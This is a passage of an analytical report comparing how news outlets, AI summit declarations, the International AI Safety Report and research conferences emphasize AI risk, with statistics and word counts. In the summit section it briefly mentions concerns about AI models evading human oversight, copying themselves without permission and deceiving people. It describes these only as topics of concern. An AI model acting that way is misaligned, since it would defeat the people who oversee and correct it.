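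The researchers tested each row with a chi-square test, which compares the actual number of articles with the number expected if the country made no difference. Across all six countries, 36% of the harm articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental risks, so the expected number for India's 1,255 harm articles was about 454. The actual number was 363, and this shortfall accounts for about half of the row's test statistic (χ² = 54.76, p < .001).

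Every row except privacy and security differed significantly between countries. The evidence is weakest for misinformation (p = .026) and human-computer interaction (p = .04), and neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for seven tests.

The test also treats articles as independent, although many came from the same newsroom. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli articles and the Daily Maverick 72% of the South African ones. South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic risk may therefore reflect one publication's interests more than the country's.

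### American outlets on the left and right

The researchers also grouped the 69 American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The outlets at the two ends emphasized different dangers:

| Kind of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
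| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets reported misuse most, and left-leaning outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental risks most. But the second ranking depends on a difference of half a percentage point, or about five articles out of roughly 980, so a few classification errors could reverse it.

Coverage of socioeconomic risk also does not shift steadily from left to right. It was most common in the right-center group (40.2%), and the widest gap was between two groups on the right. Most of the right-center articles came from Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business, and business publications naturally write about jobs and competition. About three quarters of the roughly 460 articles in the right-leaning group came from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. The first two mostly publish commentary, so some of the apparent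 political difference may be a difference between commentary and reporting.

The share of articles covering each of the seven kinds of risk varied significantly with the outlet's political leaning. The test statistic was largest for discrimination and toxicity (χ² = 116.52), where the two sides' complaints also differed most. Right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of color, and that training on Wikipedia could skew ChatGPT against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of color, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect.

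The two sides accused each other in similar terms when they wrote about misuse. Right-leaning outlets warned of attempts to "make AI woke" and "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning outlets warned that AI could "push far-right agenda on social media". The researchers call this language politicized but give examples without counting how often it appeared. Some of the wording may be GPT-4o's, since the researchers asked it to summarize the harms rather than copy the journalists' sentences.

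Articles about AI safety contained less of this language but still differed in subject. Left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems and guardrails that users could easily break. Right-leaning outlets paid more attention to extinction and loss of control over civilization. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues found a similar pattern, although GPT-4o classified harms less accurately in that study. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of harm articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning outlets. For environmental risk, the shares were 0.7% and 2.4%.

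Some of that study's more striking figures come from very small groups of articles. Right-leaning outlets in Oceania mentioned existential risk in 23.1% of their articles and societal risk in 61.5%. Both percentages are consistent with a group of 13 articles, three of which mentioned existential risk.

### The amount of risk coverage and its kind

These percentages describe the kinds of harm in articles that already mention a harm. They don't show how often each group of outlets writes about harm in the first place. The two are related by

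share of all AI articles = share that describe any harm × share of those that concern this kind

If 20% of a right-leaning outlet's AI articles describe a harm, and 43% of those concern misuse, then misuse appears in 8.6% of all its AI articles. If 50% of a left-leaning outlet's AI articles describe a harm, and 36% of those concern misuse, then misuse appears in 18%. The left-leaning outlet's share is about twice as high, even though misuse makes up a smaller part of its harm coverage. The researchers also had the articles that describe no harm, so they could have calculated the share of AI articles describing a harm for each political group, but they don't report it.

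Outlets with equal amounts of risk coverage can still draw opposite complaints from their readers. Suppose two newspapers each publish 100 articles about AI, 30 of them about risk. In the first, 25 of the 30 concern jobs and discrimination and five concern loss of control. In the second, the numbers are reversed. A subscriber to the first who fears loss of control and a subscriber to the second who worries about jobs will each find five articles on the danger that matters to them, and both can truthfully complain that their newspaper neglects it.

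An editor who responded by printing more about "risk" in general could make matters worse for both. The first newspaper might add ten articles on jobs, and its worried subscriber would see them as further evidence that nobody takes loss of control seriously.

### Tone and language about the future

In an older study, *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere (2023) analyzed 7,840 articles from American and British outlets and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones. Dolan (2023), in *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence*, reports that the articles mentioned "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" and appeared between May 2019 and May 2021. The liberal group included the New York Times and the Guardian, and the conservative group included the Wall Street Journal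 and the Daily Mail.

Concern that AI would magnify social biases statistically accounted for the difference in tone, while concerns about privacy and unemployment did not. Coverage also became more negative after George Floyd's death in May 2020, which drew attention to racial bias. But Yi and colleagues measured tone with word lists, which probably score articles about racism as negative regardless of their conclusions about AI. Part of the link between concern about bias and negative tone may therefore come from the method.

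The gap that Yi and colleagues found probably doesn't arise because liberal outlets are more negative in general. *The Language of Bias* (Jiang, 2024) found that conservative publishers were more negative than liberal ones in 2.5 million American news articles on all subjects from 2010 to 2022. But that study covered different outlets and measured tone with a different program. The Wall Street Journal's focus on business could also explain some of the gap, since Vicsek and colleagues later found the Journal more favorable to AI than the New York Times or the Washington Post.

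*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a University of Vienna master's thesis by Paluch (2026), examined how such differences changed over time. It covers 14,752 articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" from 14 American outlets. Paluch measured tone and also language about the future, subtracting each article's standardized score for negative foresight words from its score for positive foresight words.

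Tone became slightly more negative, by 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about 0.2 over the whole period. The decline was similar in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Language about the future became slightly more positive, by 0.026 standard deviations a year. This rise was faster in centrist outlets than in left-leaning ones, by about 0.07 standard deviations a year, and than in right-leaning ones, by about 0.06. Over seven years, these differences add up to nearly half a standard deviation.

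Someone who read centrist outlets throughout the period would have seen their predictions grow more hopeful, while readers of left- and right-leaning outlets would have noticed less change. Paluch tested trends, not levels, so the thesis doesn't show which group of outlets started out more negative. It also leaves out articles that mentioned only "ChatGPT" or "generative AI", which became more common toward the end of the period.

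Paluch also compared the 30 days before and after each of three OpenAI releases. In the results section, Paluch reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the daily trend in tone turned upward in left-leaning and centrist outlets and downward in right-leaning ones, but the discussion section reports no significant change on the right. Some of the short-term estimates are also implausibly large. For example, the change in trend in centrist outlets after the release of GPT-1 would amount to almost eight standard deviations within a month. The seven-year trends are much more trustworthy than these short-term estimates.

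*Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes Mikyung Chang's analysis of 584 articles published in two South Korean newspapers soon after ChatGPT's release. The conservative Chosun Ilbo more often presented AI as economic and technological development, while the progressive Hankyoreh more often presented it as a source of ethical and social problems. Because the study included only one newspaper on each side, it is hard to tell whether politics or other editorial habits explain the difference.

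### North American caution

Differences between countries can be larger. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to infer the moral of each of 8,924 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The models reduced each moral to a few keywords, and Piper and Pearman counted a moral as cautionary if its keywords included a word such as "risk", "ethics", "privacy" or "accountability".

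Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions. The researchers counted them among all articles about AI, not just those describing a harm, so this is closer to a difference in the amount of risk coverage. However, some of the keywords are broad, so an article whose moral is that companies earn "trust" by keeping promises would also count as cautionary.

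After Piper and Pearman adjusted for how positive or negative the articles were, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They attribute most of the gap to North American news being more negative in general, because articles there that were not mainly about AI were also more negative (40.8%, compared with 14.9% to 24.5% in the other regions).

That explanation has two weaknesses. The researchers asked the models how each story represented AI, and the published prompts don't suggest that the wording changed for the comparison articles, where AI was a side topic at most. The comparison may therefore reflect passing remarks about AI instead of general gloom. Stories with a cautionary lesson about AI also usually portray it negatively, so adjusting for sentiment removes some of the difference the researchers wanted to explain.

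The cause of these differences matters less in disputes about what the coverage contains. A reader of the New York Times will probably see more cautionary stories about AI than a reader of China Daily or the Times of India, whether American editors worry about AI in particular or are gloomy about everything.

In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 6.7% of harm articles in North America and 9.0% in Europe, so more cautionary coverage overall did not mean a greater focus on extinction. An American and a European could therefore disagree about which continent's press is more alarmed if the American looks at cautionary stories in general and the European looks at mentions of extinction.

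### What reaches people through social media

Many people learn about AI from recommendation feeds, where no editor decides the balance of coverage. *Memes > Doom* analyzes about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos posted in 2026, which together had more than 2 billion views. Language models classified the videos as adopting or resisting AI, and the researchers weighted each topic by views. Adopting videos outnumbered resisting ones by about 3 to 1.

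Much of the adopting content made no argument about AI. Memes and visual effects, such as AI-generated dancing animals, made up 43% of it, and advice on careers and productivity another 25%. Leaving out the memes and effects would reduce the ratio to roughly 1.7 to 1. The resisting content had these main subjects:

| Subject | Share of resisting content |
|---|---|
| Creative theft | 22% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
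| Job displacement | 13% |
| General hatred of AI | 13% |
| Existential risk | 8% |
| Energy and data centers | 6% |

If resisting videos also made up a quarter of the views, existential risk accounted for about 2% of views across both groups. This is close to the 2.8% of news articles that mentioned existential risk in the 27-country study. However, the researchers found the videos by searching for keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI, so they missed videos that were more neutral.

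Social media platforms also differ from each other. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), which compares how several channels discuss language models in health, found that YouTube had a significantly more positive tone than news, research publicity, TikTok or Reddit. But Medianet found that Australian social media conversations about AI were mostly negative in 2025. People may well watch cheerful videos about AI and then complain about it in the comments, so the impression social media gives would depend on whether someone mostly watches the videos or reads the comments.

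View counts don't show who watched. A recommendation system could show one person 50 interviews about extinction and another none, and the totals would be the same as if each had seen 25. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025), a study of politics in general, suggests that social media may be dividing into separate platforms whose users largely agree with each other. If discussion of AI divides in the same way, the differences between individual feeds could be much larger than the differences between newspapers. Researchers would need to collect the feeds of volunteers with different views on AI to find out.

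### What differences in exposure leave unexplained

Right-leaning and left-leaning news outlets seem to differ too little in how often they mention existential risk to explain the largest disagreements about how much the media cover it. Suppose one person read only right-leaning outlets and another only left-leaning ones, and 38% of the AI articles each person read described a harm, the overall figure in the 27-country study. Existential risk would appear in about 3.5% of the first person's AI articles and 2.6% of the second's. That difference of less than one percentage point could hardly lead one of them to think the media cover little else and the other to think the media have dropped the subject.

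Averages for groups of outlets hide unusual reading habits. People like the engineer on catastrophe forums and the investor described earlier may see almost entirely different material, so exposure could explain much of their disagreement.

People also choose much of what they read, so differences in exposure can result from their views as well as cause them. Someone who thinks most journalists ignore catastrophe may subscribe to a newsletter about it, and then see more such coverage than before while still complaining about the newspapers. That person is then complaining about outlets they hardly read, and might not notice if those outlets changed.

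Differences between outlets cannot explain why two people disagree about the same article, report or event, as the students in the Beirut experiment did about the same newscasts. Earlier reading may have shaped what each person expected, but reading the same outlets now would not resolve their disagreement.

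## AI summits, safety reports and research conferences

The AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) each ended with a short declaration written by governments. Observers have described these declarations and the events around them in very different ways. Differences in reading habits can't explain a dispute over a single declaration, because anyone can read it in a few minutes.

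### Counting words in the four declarations

The official summit texts are short enough to count by hand. They are *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), the Paris statement (website of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) and the Delhi declaration (website of India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

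The counting rule includes singulars and plurals, compounds such as "risk-based" and "pro-innovation", and proper names such as "AI Safety Summit". It leaves out related words such as "safe" and "innovative", as well as headings and lists of signatories. For Seoul, the table covers only the declaration by heads of government. Each cell gives the rate per 1,000 words, followed by the number of uses:

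| Declaration | Words | Risk | Safety | Opportunity | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 1,135 | 15.9 (18) | 10.6 (12) | 2.6 (3) | 1.8 (2) |
| Seoul, 2024 | 682 | 5.9 (4) | 11.7 (8) | 2.9 (2) | 4.4 (3) |
| Paris, 2025 | 797 | 1.3 (1) | 5.0 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 3.8 (3) |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 891 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1.1 (1) | 3.4 (3) |

"Risk" became rarer at every summit, while "safety" stayed common until Paris. In texts this short, one extra use changes a rate by about one point or more, so the small movements in the last two columns mean little. But those columns show that "opportunity" did not replace "risk". The Delhi text instead has its own vocabulary, with six uses of "adoption", which never appears in the Bletchley text, and ten of "voluntary".

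Anda Bologa wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that the Delhi declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". That is correct, and the words "safe", "harm" and "danger" are also missing. The signatories came closest to the subject in a paragraph on secure and trusted AI, where they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognized the importance of industry-led voluntary measures.

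### What the word counts miss

For Seoul, the rate depends heavily on which document is counted. The day after the leaders issued their declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on a longer statement, which uses "risk" 22 times in about 1,600 words, or roughly 14 times per 1,000, close to the Bletchley rate. The ministers wrote about AI models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and about models that could evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. A third Seoul text, an annex on safety science, uses "safety" 14 times and "risk" once.

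Observers of the Seoul summit differ in a similar way. According to CEPA, the summit looked beyond the leading AI companies to how countries use AI across the economy. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh credits Seoul with advancing the aims set at Bletchley. The leaders' declaration, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, fits CEPA's account, while the ministers' statement fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's.

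Some uses of a word have little to do with its usual meaning. Two of the four uses of "risk" in the Seoul declaration are in the phrase "risk-based", which describes a style of regulation. Two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris statement are in a single sentence praising the earlier summits.

Other passages express concern without any of the counted words. The Paris signatories wanted to narrow inequalities, avoid market concentration and understand AI's effects on jobs and energy. Even the Delhi text mentions AI's growing demands on natural resources. Someone like Natasha Lennard, who cares most about present harms, could count at least four of the Paris statement's six priorities (digital divides, market concentration, the future of work and sustainability) as responses to harm, while someone like Mitch Howe, who fears catastrophe, would probably count none.

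Word counts also ignore negation. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *Read*, a transcript of the speech. A word count would include both uses of "safety", even though Vance was dismissing the topic each time.

An institution's name can change more or less than its work does. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute shortly after the Paris summit. The renaming would lower a count of the word "safety", even though the institute still tests AI models for dangers. But the institute also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, having pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, so for someone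 worried about discrimination, its work changed too.

### Was Bletchley about danger or benefits?

Early summaries of the Bletchley declaration stressed opposite things. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which introduces the text, describes a new effort to "unlock the enormous benefits offered by AI" by keeping it safe. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) has a headline about countries signing a "Declaration Of AI's Danger".

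Both summaries have support in the text. Its first two paragraphs, mostly about benefits, make up 19% of the words, while four later paragraphs, mainly about "frontier" AI (the most capable models), make up 41%. But Silicon UK overstated this risk when it reported that the signatories had agreed AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". They wrote that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and did not mention extinction or existential risk.

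Critics had complained about the summit's emphasis before the declaration was issued. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) reports that more than 100 organizations signed an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity that marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI. In the letter, which UNI Global Union quotes, they objected to speculation about "remote 'existential risks'" when people were already feeling AI's harms "in the here and now". Amnesty International UK, one of the signatories, warned against commitments that focused on "alarmist narratives".

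Their prediction was reasonably accurate. The declaration has a paragraph on present concerns, including fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and the signatories called these issues "critically important". But that paragraph makes up only 9% of the text, less than a quarter of the space given to frontier AI.

Admirers of the Bletchley summit liked it for much the same reason that critics disliked it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in the RUSI commentary, praised it as unique in taking seriously the possibility that companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the early summits were perhaps the most promising step toward international coordination on AI safety. He called the declaration's prose "the usual diplomatic drek" but valued its central message that there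 were risks and that governments would develop policies for them.

The two camps therefore agreed that Bletchley concentrated on severe risks from advanced models. They disagreed about whether it should have, partly because they differed on how much besides the summit to take into account. The letter's signatories wanted a better balance within the summit itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw it as one part of a larger diplomatic program, in which the United Nations, the OECD and other bodies were already working on AI's wider social effects and on sharing its benefits. For example, if severe risk took up 80% of one meeting and none of the year's nine others, all equally long, it would take up 8% of the total.

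A third complaint came from people who wanted less talk of danger of any kind. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes the tone and recommendations of the earlier summits as "pessimistic and foreboding". That is a harsh description of a declaration whose first sentence is about AI's enormous opportunities, but the institute was describing whole summits, including groups that wanted to slow or pause AI development. Readers can't tell from the declaration what those groups did there.

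### Paris: agreement about the shift, disagreement about its merits

*France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's account for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the British limited attendance at the Bletchley summit to 100 people from 30 countries, while the French welcomed more than 1,000 from over 100 countries to Paris. The French also replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name. President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI at the summit.

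Vance's speech lasted only about fifteen minutes, according to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), but it dominated accounts of the summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and argued that big companies often ask for safety rules that protect them from competitors. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, also quotes him comparing AI to the steam engine.

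These are eight accounts of what the summit emphasized:

| Account | Main emphasis | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Adoption, investment and optimism, with safety in the background | Mostly descriptive, but notes a growing need for guardrails |
| DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) | Competition, "almost exclusively" | Mostly descriptive |
| RUSI | Innovation and economic opportunity, with discussion of risk "excised" | Regrets the change |
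| Mowshowitz | Opposition to AI safety | Condemns the change |
| R Street Institute | Opportunity and light regulation | Welcomes the change |
| Richards (2025), for the US Chamber of Commerce | Opportunity | Welcomes the change |
| Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment* | Sustainability, human rights, inclusion and work | Welcomes the move away from existential threats, but regrets the lack of agreement on regulation |
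| Business Standard | A human-centered approach "with a focus on safety, and security" | None |

Seven of the eight accounts describe a move away from safety, at least in the sense of preventing catastrophe. The exception, a news agency report in Business Standard, closely follows the official statement, in which participants promised to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". The other seven describe the change in similar terms, but their reactions range from delight to despair, so most of this dispute is about the standards used to judge the change.

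The accounts aren't a random sample, and not all of them are independent. Mowshowitz quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's posts at length, so the most critical accounts of Paris rely partly on the same witness. R Street and Richards were mainly writing about Vance's speech, whose emphasis was clear. Still, people with such different politics would be unlikely to agree on the direction of the change if it hadn't happened.

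### Where the accounts of Paris conflict

Caroli wrote for CSIS that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents". Mark Scott disagreed, writing for DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation and technology policy. He found safety "baked into" the final statement. The statement does use the language of safety, as Scott reported, and the signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". But Caroli is right that the concerns of the earlier summits are missing. The statement doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, and it uses the word "risk" only once, about threats to the integrity of information.

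Another claim is less well supported. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in the RUSI commentary that, according to the Times, American officials had insisted that the statement avoid existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. One of his posts, which Mowshowitz quotes, presents these as subjects the statement "cannot mention". The published statement leaves out existential risk, but it refers to the UN General Assembly twice and welcomes an observatory on AI's energy impact. The Americans did not get everything they had reportedly demanded, and they did not sign the statement.

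The observers also disagreed about what had replaced safety. Mowshowitz complained that the drafters had worried about competition and employment but "not at all about any actual risks from AI". John Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues treated much the same content as a welcome response to common concerns. Both sides could agree on what the statement said and still describe it differently, because Mowshowitz did not count a threat to jobs or competition as an actual risk from AI and the Oxford group did.

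Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, thought discussion of current harms was "notably muted" at the summit too. That is hard to reconcile with the statement, but he was describing the event, where the speeches and announcements were largely about investment. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects whose posts Mowshowitz also quotes, was glad that the opening session centered on sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure, but she concluded that the summit had ended "in rupture" between people who wanted pure expansion and people who wanted oversight.

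### What people saw in Paris

Observers' impressions of the summit also depended on where they spent their time. Caroli counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some of which focused on loss of human control. She wrote that while companies and investors showed off their products, everyone else seemed to be having a separate and very lively summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had coordinated a new international report on AI safety, was "omnipresent" at these events.

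Ó hÉigeartaigh saw the same arrangement as a demotion. Researchers and companies presented their work on security threats in hotels around Paris, and Bengio's report was discussed in a back room. Both accounts can be accurate, because a safety researcher going between the hotels could have heard about little except catastrophe, while an investor at the main venue could have heard almost nothing about it. In terms of the earlier model, a(x) was large for different sessions for the researcher and the investor.

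Caroli also noticed that many companies had kept their Seoul promises to write safety frameworks, which explain how they will test for and limit severe risks. None presented its framework on the main stage.

Britain and the US refused to sign the statement for different reasons. Britain's government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address "harder questions around national security". The US government objected to its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, according to Caroli. An observer who counted both refusals as opposition to AI safety, or both as support for it, would be wrong about at least one of them.

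Tasioulas and colleagues suspected that Britain refused more to align itself with the United States than for the reasons its government gave. A year later both countries endorsed the Delhi declaration, which has only three sentences on security. That fits their suspicion better than it fits the British government's explanation, though the government may also have changed its priorities.

The same change appeared outside the summits. Kraus points out that a June 2025 statement on AI and prosperity by the G7, a group of seven large democracies, does not contain the word "safety". In 2023 the group had drawn up a code of conduct under which AI companies would test their models for dangers such as self-replication. Kraus attributes much of the shift to the Trump administration, but also to competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's growing usefulness. France had turned against strict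 rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before Donald Trump's reelection.

The summit declarations focused less on risk in 2026 than in 2023. An observer who felt that official discussion of AI was still as focused on risk may have broadened their idea of what counts as talk about risk as clear examples became rarer.

### Delhi

Observers disagreed less about the Delhi summit than about the Paris summit. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put a $200 billion boost in the headline alongside the declaration. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) says the declaration presents AI as both "a development accelerator and a collective responsibility". According to CEPA, governments at the summit cared more about AI's economic value than about containing its dangers.

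All three put economic benefits at or near the center. Business Today's second phrase, about a collective responsibility, is more doubtful, because "responsibility" does not appear in the declaration. The outlet might have meant the signatories' statement that all of humanity should share AI's benefits. A reader who saw only the headline, which says the countries "call AI a shared global responsibility", could easily have imagined a more cautious document.

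Observers disagree most clearly about whether the lack of caution is a fault. Bologa, in the CEPA article, thought the declaration set a low bar at a time when AI was being deployed very quickly, since it created no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. She also suggested that it attracted such a wide range of signatories, which included the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, because it required so little of them. The declining use of "risk" from Paris to Delhi might therefore partly reflect what 90 countries could agree to, and not just what their governments thought about AI.

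### A safety report is about risk by design

While "risk" was disappearing from the summ declarations, it remained prominent in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which grew out of a commission by governments at Bletchley. The ministers in Seoul described the report's purpose as a shared, evidence-based understanding of "the risks associated with frontier AI". The first full edition appeared shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, about two weeks before the Delhi summit. The 2026 edition reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can manage them.

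The safety report's contributors would have filled most of it with risks whatever they thought of AI overall, just as investigators who love flying would still fill an annual report on plane crashes with crashes. If pessimistic and optimistic experts would both devote 90% of such a report to risk and its management, that figure is equally probable whichever group wrote it. The likelihood ratio, from the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule, is then 1, so the figure should not change the reader's view of whether the contributors are pessimistic or optimistic.

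Experts given the same assignment could still differ on how likely each danger is, how to handle weak evidence, and whether to describe safeguards as effective. The report's judgments on these points, along with what its contributors say elsewhere, are better evidence of what they think about AI. In his own statement after the Paris summit, which Mowshowitz quotes, Bengio mentions AI's promise for health and the environment, then argues that these benefits will arrive only if leaders face the risks of advanced models.

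The report can also distort a count of official AI documents because it is many times longer than a summit declaration. Someone who counted words across the report and the Delhi declaration would find that governments' AI publications in February 2026 were almost entirely about risk, while someone who weighted the two documents equally would find that half were. A diplomat who read only the declaration would find no explicit mention of risk.

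Reactions to the first full edition of the report varied with how dangerous people thought AI was. Ó hÉigeartaigh compared it to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and thought that discussing it in a small hotel room showed how far safety had fallen. But according to his RUSI commentary, the opening speaker at the main event told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. People who accepted that advice would have had little reason to give the report a bigger room, so the two sides could disagree about how much attention it deserved without either misreading it.

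### Research papers

Unlike at summits, no government sets the agenda at research conferences. Thousands of researchers decide separately what to submit, and reviewers choose which papers to accept. The accepted papers contain far less discussion of harm than the safety report does.

The best-known study of the subject is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues closely read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, dating from 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. They annotated the reasons each paper gave for its work and the qualities it claimed. Nearly all emphasized performance, and most emphasized qualities such as generalization, efficiency and novelty. Only 15% explained how the project related to a need in society, and 1% discussed any potential for harm.

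The study counted what influential papers mentioned, so it doesn't show how many researchers worked on safety or ethics. A paper about faster image recognition might contain nothing on surveillance because its authors never considered it or thought a technical paper was the wrong place to discuss it. All the papers were also published before NeurIPS began asking authors, in 2020, to write about the broader impact of their work. After that, a paper could mention possible harms because a form required it, so a repeat of the study would probably find a much higher figure even if researchers' interests had stayed the same.

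Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 reports that six leading conferences accepted 1,278 papers on "responsible AI" in 2024, up 29% from 992 in 2023. The category covers fairness, privacy, transparency and explainability as well as safety and security. Two of the six conferences, FAccT and AIES, specialize in the ethics and social effects of computing, so their papers raise the total but are weak evidence about mainstream research.

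The increase also looks smaller when compared with the growth of the field. The four general conferences in the set (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) accepted roughly 8,300 papers in their main programs in 2023 and 11,200 in 2024, about 35% more. Responsible AI therefore made up a little more than a tenth of accepted papers in both years, and its share probably fell slightly.

### What counts as safety research

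The figure would be very different under a narrower definition. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers. Ten are about AI systems that deceive people or escape control, 25 about criminal or military misuse, 60 about fairness, privacy and other present harms, 80 about making models more reliable or easier to interpret, and 50 about training models to follow people's preferences. The other 775 have no obvious connection with safety. These numbers are invented, but the range of definitions is realistic:

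| Definition of safety research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and loss of control | 10 | 1% |
| The same, plus misuse | 35 | 3.5% |
| Present harms only | 60 | 6% |
| Loss of control, misuse and present harms | 95 | 9.5% |
| All of these, plus reliability and interpretability | 175 | 17.5% |
| All of these, plus training on human preferences | 225 | 22.5% |

The last two groups cause the most trouble because the same work can serve more than one purpose. Researchers often call training on human preferences "alignment" because it makes a model behave more as people want, but it also makes the model a better product. A company might count a paper on this training as safety work, while a critic who fears catastrophe might call it ordinary product development. Similarly, a method for seeing how a model reaches its answers could help an engineer fix a bug or an auditor detect deception.

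Authors' own labels can't establish whether a paper concerns AI risk, just as the word "risk" can't for a news article. A paper with "safe" in its title may prove that a robot arm will stay within its limits, which is unrelated to the dangers discussed at the Bletchley summit.

Political arguments over the term "AI safety" add to the confusion, because some American Republicans regard it as a cover for left-wing social policy. Kraus quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he considered censorship about race and gender. Cruz might see a paper on racial bias as typical safety research, while many of the researchers who went from hotel to hotel in Paris took safety to mean mainly preventing catastrophe.

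A conference organizer could answer complaints about too much or too little safety research by publishing the number of papers in each group instead of a single total. In the example, a person worried about loss of control would see 10 papers, and one worried about discrimination and privacy would see 60. Both might still be dissatisfied, but they could agree on what the conference had accepted.
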